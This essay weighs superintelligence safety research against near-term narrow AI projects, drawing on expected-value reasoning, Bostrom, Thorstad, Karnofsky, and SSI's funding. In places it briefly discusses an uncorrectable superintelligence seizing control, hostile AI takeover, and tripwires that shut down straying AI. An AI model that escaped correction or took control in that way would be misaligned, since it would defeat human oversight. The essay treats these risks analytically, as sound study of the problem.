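# Superintelligence Safety Alone or Near-Term Narrow AI Projects: How to Divide Effort

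## The two kinds of project and how the question arose

People who want to do good through artificial intelligence (AI) can support two kinds of project. One is research to keep a future machine, far more capable than any human, from causing a catastrophe. The other is building AI systems that do a single useful job, such as reading medical scans or forecasting the weather, and that help people within a few years. Donors, researchers and charity evaluators have argued since about 2010 over how to divide money and careers between the two, and some hold that every spare dollar and hour should go to the safety research.

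### What the terms mean

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of "virtually all" domains of interest. That wording excludes systems that outperform people only in a bounded set of tasks, as IEEE, the engineers' professional association, explains in its overview of the term. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is therefore not a superintelligence.

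Superintelligence safety is work to ensure that a superintelligence, if anyone builds one, does not cause catastrophe. Older texts usually call this goal "Friendly AI". In early 2011, for example, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian charity, was studying how to build a program that keeps modifying its own source code while holding to a constant overall goal. Its staff described this as a main question of their theoretical work in an interview with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who later made his notes public (Karnofsky 2011). Nobody had such a program, and the Institute was laying groundwork for a machine that might be decades away.

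A general optimiser is a system that can pursue goals across many domains by choosing actions that achieve them. The term describes what a system does, while "superintelligence" describes how well it thinks, so a system can be one without being the other. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, because Stalin would then have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Most of the worry about catastrophe concerns a machine that is both superintelligent and a general optimiser.

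A narrow AI project builds a system for one bounded task. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) uses the example of Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. It plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it cannot diagnose a tumour or plan a military campaign. Its users can see within the hour whether it has worked.

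### Expected value and marginal effect

To compare a safe bet with a long shot, people in this debate usually turn to expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one project will certainly save 100 lives and another has one chance in a thousand of saving a million:

- 1 × 100 = 100 expected lives
- 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected lives

The long shot has ten times the expected value, though it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving nobody. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, uses this reasoning in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it, but notes that someone averse to risk might not value the two equally.

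A donor also needs to know the marginal effect of a gift: the difference made by the next unit of money or work, given what others already do. Participants at a rationality workshop tried to calculate one for AI safety in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In their model one researcher, drawn at random from the whole profession, has the insight that leads to a powerful AI, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. They put the current risk from AI at 10%, guessed that 100 good papers would win over 30% of researchers, and priced a paper at $100,000. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

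0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹,

or three in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that is 21 expected lives per dollar. (The post has "a little over two", which is a slip by a factor of ten.)

The writers were rightly suspicious of such a large figure. Their calculation spreads the effect of 100 papers evenly over every dollar, which gives the average effect per dollar. This equals the marginal effect only if the last paper persuades as many people as the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's founder, objected to the model itself. He replied that a researcher who comes to care about safety does not learn from that how to build a safe machine, and that if that researcher retires, the next in line takes over. Another commenter pointed out that commercial or military competition favours reckless projects, so the draw would not be random. The post's main defender accepted that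 the model overestimated the benefit but doubted that it did so by orders of magnitude.

For comparisons between whole problems, 80,000 Hours breaks the marginal effect into three parts that are easier to estimate one at a time. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives already. Written as ratios, they multiply to the quantity a donor wants:

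good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. An extra dollar is also a 100,000 times larger proportional increase for a problem that receives $1 million a year than for one that receives $100 billion. But being harder to solve can cancel out a problem's advantage in scale or neglectedness. If one problem is 100 times bigger than another, but doubling the effort on it would solve only a hundredth as large a share, its size gives it no overall advantage. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and has very few institutes working on its causes, but which many scientists think is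 very hard to solve.

Anyone who applies the test to AI has to watch how broadly each problem is defined, because a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health in general. Comparing the single most promising diagnostic tool with all of safety research, dead ends included, would bias the result toward the tool, and comparing the most promising safety project with all narrow AI projects would bias it toward safety research.

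### One person, one organisation, the whole field

The question "Should we put everything into superintelligence safety?" can be about a career, an organisation's budget or the efforts of everyone who works on AI, and the answer may be different for each.

For one person, talent and motivation matter a lot. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so a gifted medical-imaging engineer might do more good in that job than as a mediocre theorist of machine goals. One person can also specialise completely without recommending that others do the same, because their work will continue.

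80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. It would keep its existing material on other problems online. Part of its reason was that people had so far done fairly little to reduce the risks, an argument from neglectedness that weakens as more people take up the work.

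The field as a whole cannot treat anyone else's effort as fixed, so it has to consider the value of the hundredth researcher on a problem as well as the first. Acting as a group also changes how to judge a small chance of success. In the comments under GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the philosopher Nick Beckstead compared work on existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) with voting. In some swing states, a single vote has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding an American presidential election, yet voting can be reasonable because the voter belongs to a large group whose joint action matters. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, since few people were likely to work on existential risk. Even so, one donor's minute chance of changing the outcome does not show that the field's chance is minute.

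### How the dispute began

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. By 2010 some of its admirers also read GiveWell, and they kept asking what GiveWell thought of the Institute. GiveWell's staff then concentrated on areas such as international aid. Karnofsky replied in the June 2010 post. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

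The comments on the post anticipated much of the later debate. Paul Crowley asked how even the most efficient charity for people alive today could match one that slightly reduced existential risk. Robert Daoust answered that present benefits are actual, "while risks are only 'risks'". Karnofsky's view was somewhere between theirs. He wrote that a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of investment, but that he had yet to hear of a proposal with a non-negligible expected effect on human survival. It bothered him that the arguments for such charities would sound equally good regardless of their plans and people. He thought projects with tangible results in the short or medium term were more accountable and more likely to succeed.

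The sums involved were small. In the Singularity Institute's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), two donors offered to match gifts, and the Institute listed its work that year as over a dozen conference presentations, a fellowship programme and a draft book on rationality. Two months later, its staff told Karnofsky that they spent about $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for more money, though a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

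Narrow AI entered the argument at the same interview, as a test of competence. Karnofsky suggested that if the Institute had unusual insight into general AI, it should be able to produce something benign and marketable along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. That would bring in money and prestige and hold the staff to a standard other than their own intuition. The staff declined, saying that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI could work directly against their mission. So GiveWell originally weighed safety research against proven aid to people alive today. Treating useful narrow AI as a rival cause in its own right needs a separate defence.

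Critics inside AI research had a different complaint. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Ben Goertzel reconstructed the Institute's argument that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably improve itself very fast and end up with values that leave no room for humans. He agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises but rejected the premises.

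Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the two matching donors, took the Institute's side in a long exchange with Karnofsky. He hoped for tools such as "tripwires", which would automatically shut down an AI whose behaviour strayed from expected norms, but conceded that nobody could assess their exact value so far in advance. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). The Singularity Institute (2011) quoted Tallinn in an appeal for $100,000 at the end of that year, including his warning that humanity has "only one shot" at the transition to machines smarter than people.

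Karnofsky set out his full case against funding the Institute in May 2012. By October 2013, when he discussed strategy with its leaders again, it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and planned to write up open problems in Friendly AI and hold workshops (Open Philanthropy, 2013). Karnofsky (2016) later recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met had argued that the goal was so large that even an "infinitesimal chance of success" would be enough. The Institute's own staff had disowned that argument in the 2011 interview. Supporters and staff therefore defended the same donations on different grounds, and an objection to one defence might not apply to the other.

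### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Many writers describe this as a quarrel between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people who use those words run together four different things, each a matter of degree. Applied to the two kinds of project, the four look roughly like this:

| Dimension | What varies | Superintelligence safety | A tool that reads medical scans |
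|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced the AI system is | Far beyond present systems | Present systems |
| Impacts | How far ahead the effects on society lie | From the system's arrival onward, perhaps permanently | Mostly immediate |
| Certainty | How well people understand the issue | Largely speculative | Fairly well understood |
| Extremity | How large the effects are | Up to human extinction | Moderate |

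The two kinds of project differ in the capabilities of the AI systems they address, but the dispute over which to fund is mainly about how certain and how extreme the problems are. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones is perhaps a central cause of the split among researchers. The timing of impacts matters less than the labels imply, because present-day systems can have very long-lasting effects. For example, biased algorithms could entrench an inequality that later generations cannot undo. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might therefore still choose to work on narrow AI.

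The labels have also caused confusion in real debates. AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk today.

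Expected dates have also moved closer since then. In 2012 Karnofsky summarized the Institute's view as some chance of a vastly superhuman machine within 20 to 100 years. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI plausible "within the next decade", and the version it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the date as 2030 (80,000 Hours, 2025). AGI requires less capability than superintelligence, but by 2026 many researchers no longer regarded superintelligence as distant either. If they are right, it is a mistake to call superintelligence safety "long-term", and even a donor who cares only about people alive today has a direct stake in it.

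## The case for working on superintelligence safety alone

Plenty of people accept that superintelligence safety deserves some money and some careers. The claim that it deserves all the effort of people who want to do good through AI is much stronger, and it takes five premises to get there:

1. More depends on whether a superintelligence is safe than on any other problem people could work on.
2. If a superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, the gains from every other project end with it.
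3. If a superintelligence is safe, it will soon produce what those other projects were aiming at, such as better diagnosis and cheaper medicines.
4. Very few people work on superintelligence safety, so an extra person or dollar makes an unusually large difference.
5. The problem is so hard that people make progress on it only if they give it their whole attention.

If all five are true, every spare dollar and hour should go to superintelligence safety.

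80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* gives the simplest version of the second premise, that survival should come first because a civilisation that survives keeps its chance to solve everything else. That is true, but it weakens the case for rival projects less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence destroys humanity. A vaccine whose benefits would otherwise last forever then loses about a tenth of its expected value. A scanner that catches a patient's cancer this year loses even less, since she may live most of her extra years before any catastrophe.

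The third premise covers the case where the superintelligence turns out safe. It then makes the scanner obsolete, and the scanner's whole contribution is the good it did in the meantime. Together the two premises seem to leave narrow AI projects with benefits that are either destroyed or made redundant. They omit the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence for a very long time, in which case the scanner keeps its value. Even if a superintelligence does arrive, it won't help people who have already died.

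The fourth premise weakens as more people join the field. The fifth is plausible for a single researcher or a small laboratory but not for everyone collectively, because one group can focus entirely on safety while another builds scanners.

### Bostrom's calculation

The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise. The best-known case for that premise, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two is bigger, but Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much bigger, because only the third outcome ends human history, which may otherwise continue for another billion years.

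Bostrom puts numbers on this. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. With a lifespan of 100 years, that makes

(10⁹ people × 10⁹ years) ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

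10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million lives, from a change in risk far too small for anyone to measure.

He regards this as his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. Including them, he gets at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰. (His own inputs give 10³⁰. At this scale, even an error of ten billion times makes no difference to the argument.)

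Bostrom uses these sums to derive a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he grants that there are other moral ends.

The calculation depends on how much future people count. Bostrom assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. Many people reject the last part because they see no duty to bring happy people into existence. If only the eight billion people now alive count, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is worth 80 lives instead of a hundred million. A reduction of a full percentage point would still be worth 80 million lives, so someone with this view can care a great deal about superintelligence if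 they think large reductions are achievable.

Bostrom's calculation also applies equally well to engineered pandemics or nuclear war, and he suggests that the most cost-effective step may be to fund the analysis of a wide range of existential risks. Anyone who uses the calculation to argue for working on superintelligence safety alone also has to show that a dollar spent there reduces total existential risk more than a dollar spent on any other risk.

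### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but he still thinks estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high.

His first objection concerns the 10⁻⁸, which Bostrom treats as an extra chance of getting the entire billion-year future. To get that future, humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000, which reaches 10⁻⁸ only if r is below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put the figure for this century at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. So a change that looks tiny when stated for the whole future can require an enormous change in the risk per century, and people today have little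 control over what happens a thousand centuries from now.

It is more realistic to ask what people gain by reducing the risk in their own century when later centuries stay dangerous. If v people live in each century and the risk is always r, the expected number of future lives is about v(1 − r)/r. Reducing this century's risk by a small amount d adds vd/r lives. With Bostrom's billion people, the results are:

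| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future lives | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| None after this century, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 10¹² | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4 × 10⁹ | 50 |

The middle column follows Thorstad, and the last applies Bostrom's reduction to a single century. The bottom row is a problem for anyone who argues that humanity faces grave danger from many sources. The more dangerous later centuries are, the less valuable it is to survive this one, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

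Thorstad shows how this changes Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In their most favourable model, the cost was between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life. Thorstad kept their inputs but assumed a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, and that the spending affected only the present century. The cost rose to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

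Thorstad's other main objection is that we shouldn't expect the population to stay at whatever level the Earth can support, because fertility is falling almost everywhere. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe, and Bostrom's reduction in risk would be worth 200 or 300 lives.

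One reply is that groups with high fertility will make up a growing share of the population and reverse the decline. Another is that technology will make raising children much easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling fast in high-fertility groups too, and that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far. These are reasonable grounds for doubting a recovery. But I would not trust any projection of births over the next two thousand years, and Thorstad also invites readers to be uncertain.

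Thorstad's population argument also leaves out minds that run on computers. This omission matters more for superintelligence than for pandemics or asteroids, since a civilisation with a safe superintelligence could presumably create such minds, and they make up nearly all of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. Thorstad does test one very optimistic future without them. In a model by Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, and a million dollars spent on survival does more good than the same sum for global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad changes the model so that each colony grows for a thousand years before it sends out ships, that threshold falls to about 0.15%.

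The most important reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad names but mostly sets aside. It holds that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. If that is true, the top row of the table is roughly right. If the hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true, Bostrom's reduction is still worth about a million lives in expectation (1% of a hundred million), even if the other 99% of the probability adds almost nothing. This argument again relies on a small probability of a huge benefit, and whether such probabilities should count is a separate dispute.

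This reply is stronger for superintelligence safety than for most other causes. A safe superintelligence might help prevent both pandemics and nuclear war, and so end the time of perils, whereas preventing a pandemic does nothing about nuclear war. This argument extends the third premise by adding survival to the benefits a superintelligence would provide. It is also speculative, because a world with one safe superintelligence could still build unsafe ones.

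### Yudkowsky and Baez

An exchange between Yudkowsky and John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, centred on the fourth premise. In the summer of 2010 Baez decided to leave quantum gravity and abstract algebra for something more practical, and was interviewing people to help him choose. He spoke to Yudkowsky that autumn and published the conversation in 2011.

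Baez believed that the world was in the middle of a mass extinction, and he wondered whether AI would come too late to help. He thought that perhaps he should work on short-term solutions, since with billions of people on the planet, not everyone had to do the same thing.

Yudkowsky replied that the arrival date should not dominate the decision. He first argued that people judge scale badly. In one experiment, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. He concluded that because the warm feeling of helping has so little to do with how much people help, they have to deliberately compare the scale of problems and their own marginal effect.

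On scale, he compared a future in which 95% of today's non-primate species survive with one in which 80% do. He thought the difference was small next to the difference between intelligent life thriving and dying out. On marginal effect, he noted that millions of people already worked on the environment and practically nobody worked on Friendly AI. If the numbers were reversed, with ten people working on the environment and millions on Friendly AI, he could see giving the next dollar to the environment.

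Yudkowsky thought that solving a short-term problem might reduce existential risk indirectly, but probably much less efficiently than working on the risk itself. If people gave that as their reason for choosing a short-term problem, he would suspect that warm feelings or status had really driven the choice. The LessWrong thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* opens more cautiously, agreeing with him in principle but noting that global warming, and even American involvement in Libya, must have some influence on existential risk. Bostrom similarly claims that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. If that is right, nobody can assume that a successful narrow AI project has no effect on survival, though it may be very hard to tell whether it helps or harms.

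Yudkowsky thought most people could not work effectively on Friendly AI, and suggested that they look at other existential risks, spread better habits of reasoning, or earn money and donate it where it would do the most good. His argument supports an exclusive focus on existential risk at the margin. He put Friendly AI first because he thought it had the greatest scale and the fewest people working on it, and because it suited his own abilities.

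Baez responded, "Ably argued!" When a commenter assumed that he had then gone back to his usual pursuits, Baez wrote that the interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense". He thought it only made sense to do something new, and that it should involve mathematics because he had spent 40 years getting good at it.

But he didn't switch to AI. He said he might choose a high chance of a small good effect, such as teaching mathematics to students, where others would choose a tiny chance of a very large one, such as preventing a hostile AI takeover. He thought both choices could be rational.

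A commenter objected, citing a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to the theorem, anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, which economists call utility. On this view, nobody consistent can be averse to risking utility itself. Baez answered that the theorem assumes people can list their options and rank them, and that someone changing career can do neither. The commenter asked how Baez could then justify picking one option over another.

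The theorem is weaker than this objection suggests, because it leaves open what a person's utility depends on. Suppose Baez's utility grows with the square root of the number of people he helps. Compare a one-in-a-million chance of helping a billion people with a 90% chance of helping ten students:

- Expected number of people helped: 1,000 against 9
- Expected utility: 0.000001 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.03 against 0.9 × √10 ≈ 2.8

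Baez would be consistent in choosing the students, but it is less clear that this is a good way to value other people. It makes the billionth person count for far less than the first, even though that person has just as much to lose. Another commenter suggested that Baez might value being certain that he had made some difference. That wish is understandable, but it is more about the giver than the people who need help.

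In April 2011 Baez explained his choice on his blog, and the LessWrong post *What To Do* (2011) quotes and discusses his explanation. He was working on the Azimuth Project, which included developing a mathematics of networks that might help people understand complex systems. He admitted that it might fail, but said it was at least trying something new. So Baez had accepted Yudkowsky's point about crowded fields and used it to look for neglected work within one. Someone who builds narrow AI tools can do the same, for instance by choosing a disease that no company finds profitable.

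The post's author suspected that people who understood the case for Friendly AI and still did something else were rationalising. One commenter replied that they might just estimate the probabilities differently. Carl Shulman said that people who care a lot about health in poor countries mostly don't give up their other projects, and he recommended that anyone with two aims compromise between them and do both well. His advice answers the fifth premise over a whole life, though a researcher can still need long stretches of undivided time.

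### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has built its business plan around working only on safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It argues that this single focus keeps management overhead and product cycles from distracting its staff, and that its business model protects safety from short-term commercial pressure.

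Investors have put billions of dollars into this. SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership that would increase SSI's computing power by an order of magnitude, along with an investment of undisclosed size from Nvidia, the chipmaker. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence*, cites *The Economist* in putting that investment at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $8 billion. The Israeli business newspaper Globes gives a total of $7 billion. By comparison, the Singularity Institute was spending about $500,000 a year in 2011.

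Sutskever has become less firm about going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw an advantage in avoiding daily market competition. But he put more weight than before on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine a very powerful system until they see one. He said even a "straight shot" would involve a gradual release. He also argued that AI was returning to an age of research after five years of progress mainly from scale, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

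By August 2026, SSI's first release seemed close. Gavin Baker, one of its investors, said that the company planned to launch the model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, said he had access to an unnamed new model and called it the most important release of the year. Observers guessed that the model was SSI's and that it could keep learning after training, but neither guess was confirmed. Globes reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. If so, SSI is not fully protected from commercial pressure. Globes also quoted AI consultant Uri Eliabayev, who warned that constant learning might change a model's nature in unexpected ways. Singh's account of SSI mentions no released model.

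### Building a superintelligence or only studying its safety

SSI aims to build a superintelligence. A donor who accepts the five premises could instead fund research on how to make one safe and leave others to build it. Singh's example is the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit that works on safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment.

Yudkowsky's original plan, as he told Baez, was to finish the theory, implement it and run the AI. When Open Philanthropy asked about MIRI's strategy in 2013, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". He wanted careful people to build the AI because the first one to pass some threshold of self-improvement might gain a decisive lead, and because careless developers have the easier task. Baez noticed a related danger, that cautious people who avoid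 a risky line of research leave it to people who are less cautious than average.

The case against building superintelligence is that even a careful developer adds to the number of companies trying to build it. SSI plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but by August 2026 it had published no research that would let outsiders judge whether it can. If it builds superintelligence without making it safe, it will cause the catastrophe its founders set out to prevent. Its existence may also push competitors to hurry.

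The fourth premise also fits the two activities differently. Building advanced AI is no longer neglected. Singh reports that investors put $23 billion into 29 new research laboratories in two years, on top of what the established companies spend. A donor who relies on neglectedness needs to know how many people study safety without building AI, but can infer little about that from Singh's figure. Researchers who don't build AI have a different weakness because their results protect nobody until a developer adopts them.

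## The case for ignoring a project that will almost certainly fail

Bostrom's calculation gives the value of lowering the risk of extinction by a certain amount, but it doesn't show that anyone can lower it. This leaves room for an objection that accepts all his numbers. Nobody can simply choose to have a safe superintelligence. People choose actions, such as writing a paper or hiring a researcher, and an action is only as valuable as the difference it makes. If V is the value of reaching the goal, then

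value of an action = (chance of reaching the goal with the action − chance without it) × V

If the action leaves the chance of success unchanged, the bracket is zero and the size of V doesn't matter. A perpetual motion machine would supply the world with free, clean energy, yet no government weighs that benefit against the benefits of solar panels, because no amount of work would bring such a machine any closer. According to the objection, superintelligence safety is in the same category because nothing anyone can do today gives it a real chance of success, so people should work on something they can finish, such as a tool that reads medical scans.

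Under this formula, a project can have value even if it will probably fail. A treatment that fails 95% of patients is valuable if it saves the lives of the other 5%. To dismiss safety research, a critic has to show that it barely changes the chance of a good outcome, which is harder than showing that a good outcome is unlikely.

### Finishing a Friendly AI and working towards one

In a 2012 LessWrong debate on this point, a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, wrote that he disagreed with the Singularity Institute mainly about time. He doubted that anyone could build a Friendly AI soon enough, so he wanted to explore alternatives, such as an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, or software copies of human brains. He described these as "less likely to work, but more likely to be implementable".

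A critic asked how a method that was less likely to work could be the better bet. The Oxford researcher explained that he was splitting success into two stages. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky both approved a design for a Friendly AI, he would expect it to work, but he doubted they would ever get that far. They were more likely to agree on how to build an Oracle, although the finished Oracle was less likely to be safe. Some invented figures show how this could favour the Oracle:

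- Friendly AI: 1% chance of finishing it × 90% chance that it then works = 0.9%
- Oracle AI: 30% chance of finishing it × 20% chance that it then works = 6%

The critic still didn't see why it mattered whether a project reached its own stated goal. A third commenter answered that people can't simply decide to complete a Friendly AI. They can only take steps that might lead to one, so they have to judge the project by how likely those steps are to succeed. "Non-implementable" meant that the available steps had no reasonable chance of producing a Friendly AI, however good a finished one would be. The commenter added that a sandwich is less impressive than an interstellar society with wormholes for transport, but was still the right thing to make for lunch because it would work and might be fairly good.

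The sandwich illustrates the reasoning well, but it makes the factual claim look easier to establish than it is. Someone in a kitchen can do nothing about wormholes, but people disagree about whether anyone can do something about superintelligence. The alternatives in this exchange were also other ways of surviving superintelligence. The critic agreed that a Friendly AI was unlikely to arrive in time, but thought the alternatives were unlikely to succeed too, which made current research about as valuable as the alternatives. At most, then, the exchange supports changing methods. Someone who wants to leave the problem altogether has to compare it with different problems.

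Another LessWrong commenter did make such a comparison. Suppose an unfriendly AI will wipe out humanity with a probability of 60%, and a second danger will do so with a probability of 10% if AI does not. Let *a* be the chance that work on AI prevents the first catastrophe and *b* the chance that work on the other danger prevents the second. Work on AI is the worse choice if

0.6*a* < 0.1*b*, or *a* < *b*/6.

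People should work on AI, the greater threat, unless it is more than six times as hard to prevent as the second catastrophe. If they have a 12% chance of preventing the second catastrophe, for example, they should work on AI only if their chance there is better than 2%. A narrow AI project usually has far less at stake than human survival, so the difference in difficulty would have to be much larger to justify choosing it instead.

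### Karnofsky's reasons for expecting failure

Karnofsky gave the most detailed reasons for thinking that safety research would make no difference. He had begun to work them out in a May 2011 phone call with Tallinn, and the two edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and worried that there might be no bomb, or a very different one from what they imagined, and that their attempts to defuse it might be the actions most likely to set it off.

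Karnofsky was willing to assume that there was a bomb, but he said that none of them knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might or might not be on the way. If people understand a bomb so poorly that their ideas won't help the squad when it comes, he argued, they should work on other important problems. He expected better tools for studying intelligence to make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone needed it, and compared that work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

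Tallinn answered that intelligence had already transformed the planet over the last 100,000 years, so the burden of proof was on those who said the Institute's work could not be useful. His evidence shows that AI may well be dangerous, which Karnofsky had granted, but not that the Institute could help. A better reply is that a field has no experts until somebody starts studying the problem while still ignorant about it, and this early work can help train later experts even if they discard all its conclusions.

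A year later, Karnofsky imagined that the Singularity Institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument, which it believed was airtight, that the machine's goals were Friendly. He also imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. If the Institute then switched the machine on, he thought the chance of a catastrophe was over 90%.

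Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers have tried for decades to prove their systems secure and still find errors in their proofs or in their formal definitions of security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might correctly give the machine the values they intended, but those values might prove disastrous, or the machine might have good goals but a flawed model of the world. Several moderate risks can add up to a large one. If a launch had to avoid four independent errors, and had a 56% chance of avoiding each, it would succeed less than 10% of the time (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.098).

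These examples reflected a general belief that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. If a navigation app sends drivers into a lake, its developers can update it the next day. Nobody could correct a superintelligence that had already taken control, so its makers would be placing what he called "the world's largest bet" on a theory they had never tested.

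The 90% figure estimates the chance of catastrophe if the machine is switched on, so it doesn't directly measure what the research is worth to a donor. Even the decision to switch it on depends on the alternative. If a careless company would otherwise launch a superintelligence with a 99% chance of catastrophe, a Friendly AI with a 90% chance would be an improvement. Karnofsky thought people had a safer option, software that gives advice without acting on it. The research might also persuade researchers not to launch anything.

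In a separate objection, Karnofsky put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical at over 90%. If both predictions had to be wrong for the Institute's plan to succeed, its chance would be below 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, before counting the chance that it never built the machine. This calculation treats both figures as exact and independent, which Karnofsky did not claim. Taken as they stand, his estimates make the project unlikely to succeed, but a chance of slightly less than 1% would still be far from infinitesimal.

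Karnofsky later weakened his general rule about feedback. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he still thought that feedback loops were powerful and that many people underrated them, but he now saw reasonable hope for projects without them. Much of his evidence came from the history of philanthropy. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Open Philanthropy's longer version of that essay, describes his scan of 100 claimed successes. Many had involved less feedback than he expected and had turned out close to the original vision. He doubted that they were just the lucky survivors of a much larger number of failures.

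This is a good reason to doubt that every project based on careful reasoning is hopeless. It is less relevant to switching on a superintelligence, because a foundation can usually close a failed project and fund something else.

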